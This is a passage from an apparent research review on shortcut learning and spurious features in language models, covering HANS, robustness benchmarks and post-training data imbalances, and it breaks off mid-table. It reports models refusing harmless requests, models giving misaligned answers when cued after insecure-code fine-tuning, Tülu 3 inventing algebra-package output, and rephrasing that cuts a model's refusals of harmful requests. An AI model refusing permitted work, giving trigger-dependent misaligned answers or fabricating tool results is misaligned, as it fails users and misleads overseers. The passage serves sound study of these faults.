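Random label flips don't favour any particular feature, so this experiment doesn't measure reliance on spurious features. It may still show a side effect of what helps on HANS. For a model that follows the overlap rule, minority examples and mislabelled ones contradict the rule in the same way. Ignoring such examples protects the model from wrong labels but preserves the shortcut. A model that learns from a few exceptions, as RoBERTa seems to do on MNLI, might therefore also learn more from wrong labels. This is only a possibility, because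 Mishra and colleagues didn't test it, and random errors in 30% of the data are very different from consistent exceptions in 0.2% of it.

### Effective robustness

Pretrained models are usually more accurate on their training source as well, so their higher scores on new text may only mean that they are better everywhere. Effective robustness, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured for image models, separates the two with a trend line fitted to baseline models:

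effective robustness = accuracy on the new data − the accuracy that the trend line predicts from in-distribution accuracy

Suppose the baseline models follow a line that predicts 60% accuracy on new data for a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy, and 75% for a model with 90%. Model A scores 90% in-distribution and 75% on new data. Its effective robustness is zero because it lies on the line, even though it loses only 15 points where a typical 80% model loses 20. Model B scores 80% and 66%. It is less accurate than model A on both tests, but its effective robustness is 6 points because its in-distribution accuracy predicts only 60% on new data.

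The film reviews allow a rough version of this comparison. Three of the older networks scored between 91.0% and 91.3% on IMDb, their training source, and between 79.9% and 83.0% on SST-2. BERT base scored 91.8% on IMDb and 87.6% on SST-2. It was less than a point ahead on IMDb and at least 4.6 points ahead on SST-2, so in this case pretraining improved accuracy more on the new dataset than on the training source.

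The results on HANS suggest the same conclusion. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, ESIM and BERT without pretraining were ten points apart on MNLI, but both scored close to 50% on HANS. A line through their scores is nearly flat, and pretrained BERT base scored about 13 points above it on HANS. But two models are a poor basis for a trend, and because neither came near BERT base's accuracy on MNLI, the estimate assumes that the line stays straight beyond them.

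### Trend lines that bend

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that such lines sometimes bend. They used a benchmark called BOSS, which covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets from other sources. They thought earlier comparisons had been too easy, so they looked for test sets that differed from the training data and on which a trained model did badly. By their measure, SST and IMDb are among the most similar of the sentiment datasets they considered. A T5 model trained on Amazon product reviews scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb, but only 49.9% on tweets.

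They varied ordinary accuracy by changing the model's size, the length of training, the number of examples and the share of weights trained. As ordinary accuracy increased, accuracy on new data rose steadily for sentiment and rose slowly, then quickly, for question answering. For inference, it mostly fell at first and then rose. They suggest that models first learn spurious features, which help only on the training source, and learn the task itself later. For inference, they think the rule models learn first is word overlap or something like it.

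This agrees with how slowly BERT base learned minority examples in the fine-tuning experiments, but the evidence for the fall and rise is thin. In the illustrated case, accuracy on ANLI stays between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among the three labels. The later rise has better support. T5 with 3 billion parameters beat a smaller fine-tuned model by 1.2 points on MNLI and 9.8 on ANLI. Model size therefore seems to matter more here than Hendrycks and colleagues found, though the two models were fairly close on the sentiment datasets.

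Yuan, Chen and colleagues built a toxicity detection test set called AdvCivil by altering online comments to fool a classifier. Models that did better on ordinary comments did worse on AdvCivil. The researchers suspect that the models with better scores on ordinary comments relied more on spurious features.

The balance of labels could also explain this. Of the prompted models, T0-3B scored 10.6% on the ordinary comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA with examples in its prompt scored 89.7% and 20.2%. The two models' scores on each set add up to about 100%, which suggests that T0 called almost everything toxic and LLaMA almost nothing. If so, about nine in ten of the ordinary comments are harmless and about four in five of the altered comments in AdvCivil are toxic. Any model that learns to flag fewer comments will then gain on the first set and lose on the second, even if it uses no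 new feature.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models

The largest comparison of this kind, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), tested more than 350 question-answering models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. All except those prompted without examples learned the task from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The team then tested the models on 15 other datasets, including questions about news articles, film plots and medical papers. The baseline trend line comes from fully fine-tuned models, all of them pretrained, so the results compare ways of using a pretrained model and can't show what pretraining itself adds.

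Most of the models lay close to one line. Effective robustness was about the same across network designs and across sizes of BERT and GPT-2. Two training methods meant to improve robustness made no noticeable difference, nor did methods that adjust only a small share of the weights. On one dataset, DROP, the line bent much as it does in BOSS, with scores rising faster once a model passed about 70 on SQuAD.

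The clearest exceptions were models that answered from a prompt with a few examples or none, which on average lay well above the line. The best model with examples in its prompt scored more than ten points lower on SQuAD than the best fine-tuned model, but did about as well on the other 15 datasets. Some GPT models fine-tuned on only a few examples also lay above the line, but their advantage shrank as the number of examples grew from 16 to 1,024.

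Fine-tuning can lower effective robustness without making answers worse, for example if it adds ten points on SQuAD and leaves accuracy on other datasets unchanged. But the result does suggest that much of what fine-tuning adds is specific to the training dataset. That would include any shortcuts that work there, as well as harmless patterns like the usual length of answers. A prompted model has much less opportunity to learn either.

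BOSS shows a similar trade-off. The fine-tuned model scored 89.4% on MNLI, while GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 68.8% with no examples in its prompt. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did better on ANLI (46.8% to 36.2%) and on tweets (68.3% to 49.9%). It didn't do better on all new data. The fine-tuned model was 14 points ahead on WANLI, which GPT-3 generated from difficult patterns in MNLI. Yuan, Chen and colleagues warn that nobody knows which of these datasets the large models saw during pretraining, so memorization may account for some of their lead.

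### Whether larger models use shortcuts more

A model that hasn't been fine-tuned may still have shortcuts it picked up earlier. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, whose HANS results for chat models appeared earlier, tested eight models on six shortcuts with a collection of tests called Shortcut Suite. Three of the shortcuts are the versions of the overlap rule in HANS. The other three are the added negations and repeated phrases described earlier, and a Biblical style, which a program gave to MNLI premises by rewriting them. They prompted the models in four ways, with or without three worked examples and with or without a request to reason step by step.

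GPT-4 did best. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 100% on the non-entailments with rearranged words and 96.7% on the matching entailments, so it can't have been relying on word overlap alone there. But the paper also concludes that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. Its most striking evidence is from Llama 2. With three examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.3% on the same non-entailments, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 3.6%.

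Accuracy on non-entailments is a poor measure by itself, because a model can raise it by answering "entailment" less often. The table therefore gives accuracy on entailments and then on non-entailments, each averaged over the three parts of HANS. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 100 on entailments and 0 on non-entailments.

| Llama 2 | No examples | Three examples | No examples, step by step | Three examples, step by step |
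|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 70.1, 37.3 | 58.6, 56.0 | 65.8, 40.7 | 70.9, 38.2 |
| 13 billion | 98.2, 16.3 | 92.4, 24.3 | 55.4, 57.7 | 65.7, 40.3 |
| 70 billion | 68.8, 43.1 | 99.8, 2.8 | 72.0, 46.6 | 75.0, 52.9 |

Only the second column shows the claimed pattern. With no examples, the largest model did best on the non-entailments and the middle-sized one did worst. The 7-billion-parameter model isn't a good example of robustness either, since its two figures never average more than 58%, and a model that ignored the sentences would average 50%.

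HANS can't distinguish the overlap rule from a habit of answering "entailment", because all of its pairs have high overlap. Ordinary MNLI pairs help separate the two. With three examples, ChatGLM3-6B, one of the smallest models tested, answered "entailment" to every pair in HANS and scored 35.6% on a balanced sample of MNLI, where always giving the same answer would score 33%. Its answers therefore look like a habit. Llama 2 70B scored far higher on the same MNLI sample, so it can't have given one answer throughout. Its failure on HANS probably combines a habit with some real reliance on overlap.

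Beyond the Llama 2 results on HANS, the evidence that larger models rely more on spurious features is mixed. Llama 3 offers some support. With no examples in the prompt, its 70-billion-parameter version got 49.3% of the non-entailments right, compared with 59.2% for the 8-billion version. But the larger model did better on the entailments, and both averaged about 71% across the two kinds. When the researchers added a phrase with a negation to film reviews, accuracy fell by 8.0 points for the smallest Llama 2 model, 4.1 for the middle one and 0.7 for the largest. On PAWS, the same three models scored 49.5%, 50.0% and 52.0%. The claim therefore rests largely on Llama 2 with one style of prompt, and Llama 2's results on another task contradict it.

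The choice of examples made a big difference. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, three ordinary MNLI examples raised accuracy on the HANS entailments from 65.2% to 93.8% but lowered it on the non-entailments from 60.8% to 23.8%. With examples from the challenge data, which require knowing the shortcut, it scored 83.4% and 60.5%. That averages 72.0% over both kinds of pair, compared with 63.0% without examples. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe this result as worse than using no examples, and infer that shortcuts from pretraining outweigh what the model learns from the examples.

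### Step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias towards "entailment" most where the worked examples had hurt performance. It raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy on the non-entailments from 2.8% to 52.9%, but lowered its accuracy on the entailments by 25 points.

With no examples in the prompt, the gain was much smaller. Averaged over both kinds of HANS pair, the eight models improved by about one point. Mistral-7B gained 6.9 points and Gemini-Pro lost 3.8. GPT-4 hardly changed overall because it improved on one part of HANS and got worse on another.

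Reasoning raised average accuracy by 5.9 points on MNLI pairs with an added negation and by 5.0 points on the unaltered pairs, so most of the models seem to have become better at the task without relying much less on the shortcut. GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro were exceptions. Reasoning lowered their accuracy on the unaltered pairs by about 4 points but raised it on the pairs with a negation by 4.0 and 12.1 points, respectively.

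The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. It was rarely below 60%, and it exceeded their accuracy by more on the shortcut data than on ordinary MNLI pairs.

### Current models

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) argues that researchers are unlikely to learn much from further work on several popular older pairs of training and test sets. Contrast sets, in which small edits change the correct answer, still exposed major weaknesses in models.

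More recent tests mostly change a question's form but keep its content. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that simple paraphrases of benchmark questions lowered scores significantly but left the ranking of the models fairly stable. *ThinkBench* (2025) reports that every model tested did worse on newly built variants of reasoning problems. It also found that larger models were more robust, contrary to Shortcut Suite's claim.

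Leaked test questions may explain part of these drops. In *ThinkBench*, most models' scores fell much less on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, than on older ones they could have seen in training. Remembering answers differs from relying on a spurious feature, but both raise scores on familiar tests relative to new ones.

Language models have also become much better at handling trick questions. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions that need only everyday reasoning, and some are deliberately misleading. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The benchmark's website has since struck out its statement that people outperform every model.

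*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently current models handle easy questions. It has 544 prompts in families of four close variants, such as questions about the colours of particular letters in a neon sign. Each family's original question had to be easy for people, and at least one of five recent models had to fail it at least once in four attempts.

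The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they were consistently right across repeated attempts and variants only 85.8% of the time on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve at least one problem in every family, so they didn't lack the ability. Some of the weaker models were far less consistent. The largest gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time was 80 points.

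Random errors would produce an average similar to 86%, so that figure alone doesn't show that models use hidden shortcuts. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A model that relies on a shortcut should repeatedly fail the same variant, where the spurious feature points to the wrong answer, and pass the others. Distinguishing shortcuts from random errors requires results for each variant, and ideally variants that differ in one known feature.

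Models did better on language than the overall figure suggests, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning also helped much more on text and symbols than on images. Some families of text questions come fairly close to testing for shortcuts, such as those where the model has to suppress its natural response to follow an instruction. But the exam isn't a substitute for HANS, because Kelly and colleagues chose easy questions that would be surprising to get wrong and didn't balance the answers against any particular feature.

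### The problem of causes

None of these comparisons changes only pretraining. GPT-4 differs from Llama 2 in size, pretraining text and post-training, and OpenAI has published little about any of these. Awadalla and colleagues acknowledge that the model designs they compared were pretrained on different text. Current models often reason at length before answering, so a high score may come from checking an initial guess that was based on a shortcut. A larger pretraining dataset is also more likely to contain the test questions.

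Averages over many datasets can also hide reliance on spurious features. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa large several times with different random starts and found that its average robustness barely varied. By contrast, McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models differed enormously on one kind of HANS pair. RoBERTa's greater stability may partly explain the contrast, but an average over 15 datasets would also hide large differences on a single construction.

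Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence about causes. Warstadt and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining text, and Tu and colleagues found that the benefit of pretraining shrank when they removed the minority examples. Those experiments used small models and features chosen in advance. Researchers have begun to run automated searches for failures in assistants. These searches can find shortcuts that nobody has listed or built a challenge set for.

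## Spurious features that pretraining and mixed training data introduce

Large-scale pretraining and multi-task training themselves introduce some of the shortcuts in today's assistants. Their training data has its own regularities, and a model can learn to rely on these much as BERT learned to rely on word overlap in MNLI.

### Familiar claims

A model may answer "entailment" because it learned in pretraining that the hypothesis is true, even when the premise doesn't entail it. For example, it may answer that "George Bush resided in Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested for this in LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, which were only pretrained, and in GPT-3.5, which also had post-training.

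In one study, researchers used pairs of short sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, that share two names but differ in the verb phrase. They replaced each premise's verb phrase with a random one, so that the hypothesis rarely followed from the premise, and separately asked each model whether the hypothesis was true. Models were about twice as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when they had called the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM).

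Both answers come from the same model, so a general tendency to agree with certain sentences could explain part of this. Changing the names in the sentences gives separate evidence. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference is just as valid for any other country and food. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names chosen at random and 55.3% with common ones. The other two models also did worst with common names. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more text about something a model was trained on, the worse it is at drawing new inferences about it.

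They also split the unaltered pairs by whether the familiarity of the hypothesis points to the right answer. The scores run from 0 for random guessing to 100 for a perfect classifier.

| Model | Familiarity points to the right answer | Familiarity points to the wrong answer | Same two groups, names replaced by placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1, 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1, 18.8 |
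| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1, 46.6 |

The gap varies by dataset. On an older inference dataset, RTE-1, it was 37.1 points for GPT-3.5 but only 3.7 for PaLM.

The familiarity must come from pretraining, since LLaMA and PaLM had no other training. But McKenna and colleagues didn't vary the amount of pretraining, so their results don't show that more text makes the bias worse.

Current models seem to depend on familiarity much less. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* used premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which the models can't have seen. A model that needed to recognise a claim before accepting it would have missed many of the entailments. On the 148 items written without the usual cues, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%. But these items are easy, and they hardly test the opposite case, where the claim is familiar but the premise doesn't support it.

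### Frequent words

Pretraining also teaches a model how common words are, which gives it another shortcut for inference. A specific statement entails a more general one (someone who whispers also talks), and general words tend to be more common. A premise with a rarer verb than the hypothesis is therefore an unreliable sign of entailment. McKenna and colleagues tested this with random premises again, and with placeholders instead of names so the models couldn't recall specific claims. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the premise had the rarer verb.

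Fine-tuning on inference data doesn't correct this, because the data contain the same pattern. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) found that the pattern is weak in MNLI and strong in a dataset of counterfactual but valid inferences, where the verbs in entailed hypotheses are nearly six times as frequent as those in their premises. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the counterfactual dataset.

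Fine-tuning raised scores by 1 to 18 points on test pairs where relying on frequency gives the right answer, but changed them by less than 3 points on pairs where it gives the wrong one. The 70-billion-parameter model had the largest gap between the two kinds of pair before fine-tuning, at 13.7 points, and fine-tuning widened it only to 15.6.

Models can also pick up some of MNLI's cues before any post-training. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* found that base versions of OLMo 3, an open model, also had an advantage on MNLI-style items after nouns were deleted. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", reversed this advantage. The 32-billion-parameter version then kept 50% of its above-chance performance on MNLI-style items and 62% on items without MNLI's cues.

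The model evidently relies on such words when it can't process the rest of the sentence. This is only weak evidence that it relies on them in intact sentences, since it got 98% of the intact cue-free items right.

### A causal account

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, propose an explanation of how pretraining creates such links. They assume that a prompt X has two causes: the events it mentions, E, and its logical structure, S. Only the logical structure determines the answer, Y:

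E → X ← S → Y

A variable with two causes, like the prompt here, is called a collider. Even if its causes are independent, they can be correlated in the collected data. For example, people seldom write out arguments with absurd conclusions. In the text they do write, arguments about sensible-sounding events tend to be valid, so a model can learn to judge an argument by how sensible its events sound, without checking the logic.

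Gui and Ji write the model's prediction as

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | s) · P(s | X) · P(e | X, s), summed over events e and structures s

Gui and Ji locate the bias in the last factor. But for any given s, that factor sums to one over all events and drops out, so the formula alone doesn't produce a bias. The bias has to enter through P(s | X), when the model guesses the logical structure from the events. In later tasks, Gui and Ji treat the learned link as a hidden common cause of the events and the answer.

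They tested the idea on PrOntoQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require deduction from stated facts and rules. One version follows common sense, another swaps events so that the statements contradict it, and a third replaces events with random strings.

| Model | Follows common sense | Contradicts it | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 67.0 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 86.5 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
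| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, events replaced by random letters | 99.3 | 91.5 | 95.5 |

GPT-4o lost about 7 points when its knowledge didn't help and another 11 when its knowledge was misleading. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the loss, but adding worked examples to the prompt restored some of it, lowering the score on questions that contradict common sense from 80.3% to 73.5%. On CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, GPT-4o showed no such gap either without step-by-step reasoning, when it was close to guessing, or with it, when it scored 70% to 72%.

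Ordinary fine-tuning left Qwen's accuracy close to chance on questions that contradict common sense. Its training examples all followed common sense, so fine-tuning may have strengthened the model's reliance on it. Replacing the events with random letters in both training and testing worked much better. This method requires someone to decide that the events are irrelevant to the answer, but not to know which events mislead the model. GPT-4o has also had post-training, so McKenna and colleagues' results for LLaMA and PaLM are better evidence that pretraining is responsible.

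### Sentence patterns and subject areas

Models can also learn to link a sentence's structure to its topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* tested this with 21,606 training examples built from Wikipedia facts, such as a place's country or a book's author. The researchers gave each kind of fact its own sequence of parts of speech and deliberately vague wording, such as saying that one thing has "a fundamental association" with another. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on these examples, then tested the models on facts written in their usual sentence pattern and in the pattern of another kind of fact.

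| Instruction-tuned OLMo-2 | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by opposites | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the sentence pattern came from another area, but by no more than 3 points when key words were replaced by their opposites. The base models behaved similarly, so neither size nor instruction tuning prevented this reliance on sentence patterns.

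The design makes this result likely, though, because the wording was so vague that the sentence pattern was almost the only clue to what kind of fact the answer should be. The experiment shows that models can learn to depend on sentence patterns, but not that they would rely on the pattern over the wording when a question is clear.

The researchers then used the FLAN collection to look for the same problem in models trained on real instruction data. When judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on reworded prompts with familiar patterns and 48% on those with other patterns. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

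These gaps are hard to interpret because the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it. A model that fails with one prompt will probably fail again after a few words change, whatever caused the first failure. The researchers also call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, since they couldn't confirm that either model trained on FLAN.

A model that learns to refuse from particular datasets may also associate refusal with how the requests in those datasets are phrased. Adding phrasing typical of other training data to 1,000 harmful requests lowered the refusal rate of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct from 40% to 2.5% in the most extreme case, while one other phrasing raised it to 78.5%. Whether a safety-trained model refuses can therefore depend partly on phrasing that has nothing to do with harm.

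### Many datasets, each with its own style

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. These datasets contain examples of the behaviour but few examples of where it should stop. Murray and colleagues argue that a model can then learn to produce the behaviour in response to a dataset's incidental style.

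When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answers that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. In 20 attempts at each wording, it rejected the sum every time for "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never for "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in which wordings trigger the error, and they couldn't trace the cause because Claude's training data aren't public.

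They therefore studied Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers released all 940,000 examples from the first stage of its post-training. One of its datasets has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of these credit someone with an invention that wasn't theirs, for example by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer denies the claim. Tülu 3 learned to deny correct credits too. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he didn't.

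The core feature here is whether the claim is true, and the spurious feature is the form of the question. The 250 examples, which make up less than 0.03% of the data, include no true inventions, so the form alone predicts the right response. Pretrained models did better on HANS because they could generalise from a few hundred examples that contradicted the overlap rule. Here the same ability probably helps the model learn a shortcut from a few hundred one-sided examples.

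Murray and colleagues tested the cause by varying the number of training examples of denying false inventions and of accepting true ones. Removing examples of denial or adding examples of acceptance made the models deny fewer true inventions. Removing the rest of the dataset on pushing back also lowered this rate, so the 250 examples weren't the only cause. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions, so correcting the fault didn't remove the intended behaviour.

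Murray and colleagues traced several other faults to the same kind of imbalance. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in one coding dataset, and Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded language questions with code. Only 220 prompts teach the model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made it, yet it sometimes attributes other companies' models to Ai2.

Such cues can also lower benchmark scores. Some of Tülu 3's training tasks require it to extract information from a text and reply with a single word. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions in the style of those tasks, without changing the problems or asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B was trained on different data, and its accuracy hardly changed, so the new style hadn't simply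 made the questions harder.

In another case, adding mathematical typesetting commands to problems made Tülu 3 use a Python algebra package 50% more often. The model can't run the package, so it made up the output, and its accuracy fell. One mathematics dataset was the likely source, since 23% of its prompts contain such commands and 65% of its answers use the package.

### What the search for failures measures

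Murray and colleagues found these behaviours with an automated search. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, such as a topic and a style. The target model answers, and a judge scores how badly each answer breaks a written rule. The search keeps the worst cases, writes more prompts with similar features, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds.

The table gives the percentage of the search's 75 final results in which the model broke the rule.

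| Model | Refused a harmless request | Wrongly contradicted the user | Overlooked distress or other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
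| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These figures do not measure how often users encounter the faults. A score of 100 for refusals means the search found 75 harmless requests that the model refused, after trying thousands of prompts and keeping the worst. A low score may mean that the fault is rare or that the search was bad at finding it. The search took its prompt features from Tülu 3's training data, which may make it better at finding Tülu 3's faults than other models' faults.

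The failures recurred when Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts (the standing instructions for its Claude models) lowered it much more but did not eliminate the failures. Earlier conversation also weakened the cue in Tülu 3, even when that conversation consisted of more denied inventions. Tests with bare prompts therefore probably overstate the problem for users of finished products.

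The link to training data is well supported only for Tülu 3. For the closed models, the faults look similar, but a search of their outputs can't show what caused them.

### Size and later training

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the first stage of post-training. Murray and colleagues compared them on three learned associations between a cue and a behaviour: questions in Malay or Indonesian lead to very short answers, the phrase "Write a Python function" leads to code without an introduction, and a character's backstory in a mathematics problem leads to a particular solution format. They added each cue to ordinary prompts and measured how much more often the associated behaviour appeared.

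All three models had clearly learned the cues. The smallest was the most consistently affected, but the effects did not shrink steadily with size. Three cues are a small sample, and the researchers did most of their work on the 8-billion-parameter model. If they chose cues that were strong in that model, the larger ones would look somewhat better than they are. The result is still good evidence that a fiftyfold increase in size doesn't remove reliance on such cues.

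Later training doesn't reliably remove the cues either. After the first stage, Tülu 3 went through preference training and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some learned behaviours became stronger and others weaker, but they generally didn't disappear. The invented algebra output persisted even after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewarded correct answers.

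### Whether a more varied mixture dilutes the cues

A defender of mixed training could reply that these mixtures aren't varied enough. If every style appeared with many different behaviours, it would no longer predict any of them. Gui and Ji assume something similar about pretraining, arguing that the corpus is so large and diverse that a model can identify the events in a prompt without much bias.

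*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) offers some support from models that handle images and text. It fine-tuned two such models on varying numbers of examples with spurious correlations, then tested them on types of correlation left out of training. With more of these training examples, accuracy rose on the unseen types but fell on ordinary examples. Because the training examples were chosen for their spurious correlations, this is stronger evidence for the benefit of targeted variety than for that of simply adding more datasets.

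Earlier work had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, and other researchers had proposed diluting the insecure code with harmless data as a remedy. To test this, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code data.

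| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

On plain questions, the models gave almost no misaligned answers, even when only a tenth of the training data was harmless. With the code-like format, cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% made little difference to GPT-4o. Some misaligned answers remained even at 5%. Models trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations still gave misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues.

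The harmless data may have helped make the code format a cue. The format doesn't distinguish bad behaviour from good in a dataset of insecure code alone, but it predicts which behaviour is expected once the mixture includes harmless conversations that look nothing like code.

The same thing happened when the harmless data had a similar form to the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and no other dish did. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

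Adding data improved Tülu 3's answers to invention questions because the new examples had the same form but a different answer, which made them minority examples for that shortcut. The other 940,000 examples in the mixture had not prevented the fault, presumably because too few of them asked about real inventions in that form. This agrees with the Redwood project's finding that the number of minority examples matters more than their share. A varied mixture will probably supply enough minority examples for common styles, such as questions that begin with "Is", but not for narrow styles that appear in a single dataset.

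Some evidence suggests that dilution alone helps. In Shuieh and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning did far less damage when the misleading "no answer" pattern appeared in 10% of examples instead of 90%. Dubiński and colleagues also note that mixing lowers the overall rate of misaligned answers, even when the cue is present. But a developer who tests only with ordinary prompts may wrongly conclude that the problem has gone.

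### Finding a cue that nobody has named

Balancing the data requires someone to find the cue first. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid that step by looking for the cue in the weights. In their account, whoever assembles a dataset determines both the task and an incidental trait the examples share, such as malicious intent behind insecure code. The trait pushes the weights in the same direction with each example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions.

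They fine-tune the model once and find the largest component of the change in each weight matrix, given by two unit vectors u and v. They then start again from the pretrained model and remove that component from every gradient g:

g ← g − (uᵀ g v) · u vᵀ

This stops fine-tuning from strengthening the trait but leaves intact whatever the pretrained model represents along that direction. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, the method eliminated misaligned answers to general questions and kept 98% of task performance. It reduced misaligned answers about fivefold in a small model trained on bad medical advice, and more than halved the political drift of a model trained on financial advice from a right-leaning source.

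General questions may be too easy a test, since Dubiński and colleagues' diluted models also appeared aligned on them. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training on the same insecure code did not cause misalignment when users in the data asked for it for educational purposes. They take this as evidence that the malicious intent, not the code, is responsible. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version does give misaligned answers when the prompt resembles its training data.

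The method also assumes that the trait affects the weights much more than the task does. This is plausible when every example in a small dataset has the trait, but unlikely for 250 invention questions among 940,000 examples, because those questions would contribute very little to the largest component of the weight change.

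## What the gains cost, and what cheaper methods achieve

Pretraining can weaken a shortcut that nobody has named, but somebody has to pay for the computing. A common rule of thumb gives the approximate amount:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training uses one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make the prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights. This count leaves out some smaller computations, so the estimates that follow are rough.

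Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2019) trained BERT for a million steps of 256 sequences each. The sequences had 128 tokens in 90% of the steps and 512 in the rest, which makes about 43 billion tokens. The paper's figure of 128,000 tokens per step treats every sequence as full length and would triple the total. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa for 500,000 steps of about 8,000 sequences, each up to 512 tokens long, or some 2.1 trillion tokens. By comparison, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT base for 20 passes over MNLI's 393,000 pairs, which is 0.3 billion tokens if a pair averages 40 tokens.

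| Training | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Equivalent fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning BERT base on MNLI | 110 million | 0.3 billion | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Pretraining BERT base | 110 million | 43 billion | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 140 |
| Pretraining RoBERTa base | 125 million | 2.1 trillion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 7,600 |

RoBERTa's pretraining used more than 50 times as much compute as BERT's. Its text collection was about ten times as large, and most of the remaining difference comes from making about five times as many passes through the text.

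The next table sets these costs beside the gains on HANS. One "run" is again 20 passes of BERT base over MNLI.

| Change | Extra cost in runs | HANS points gained | Runs per point |
|---|---|---|---|
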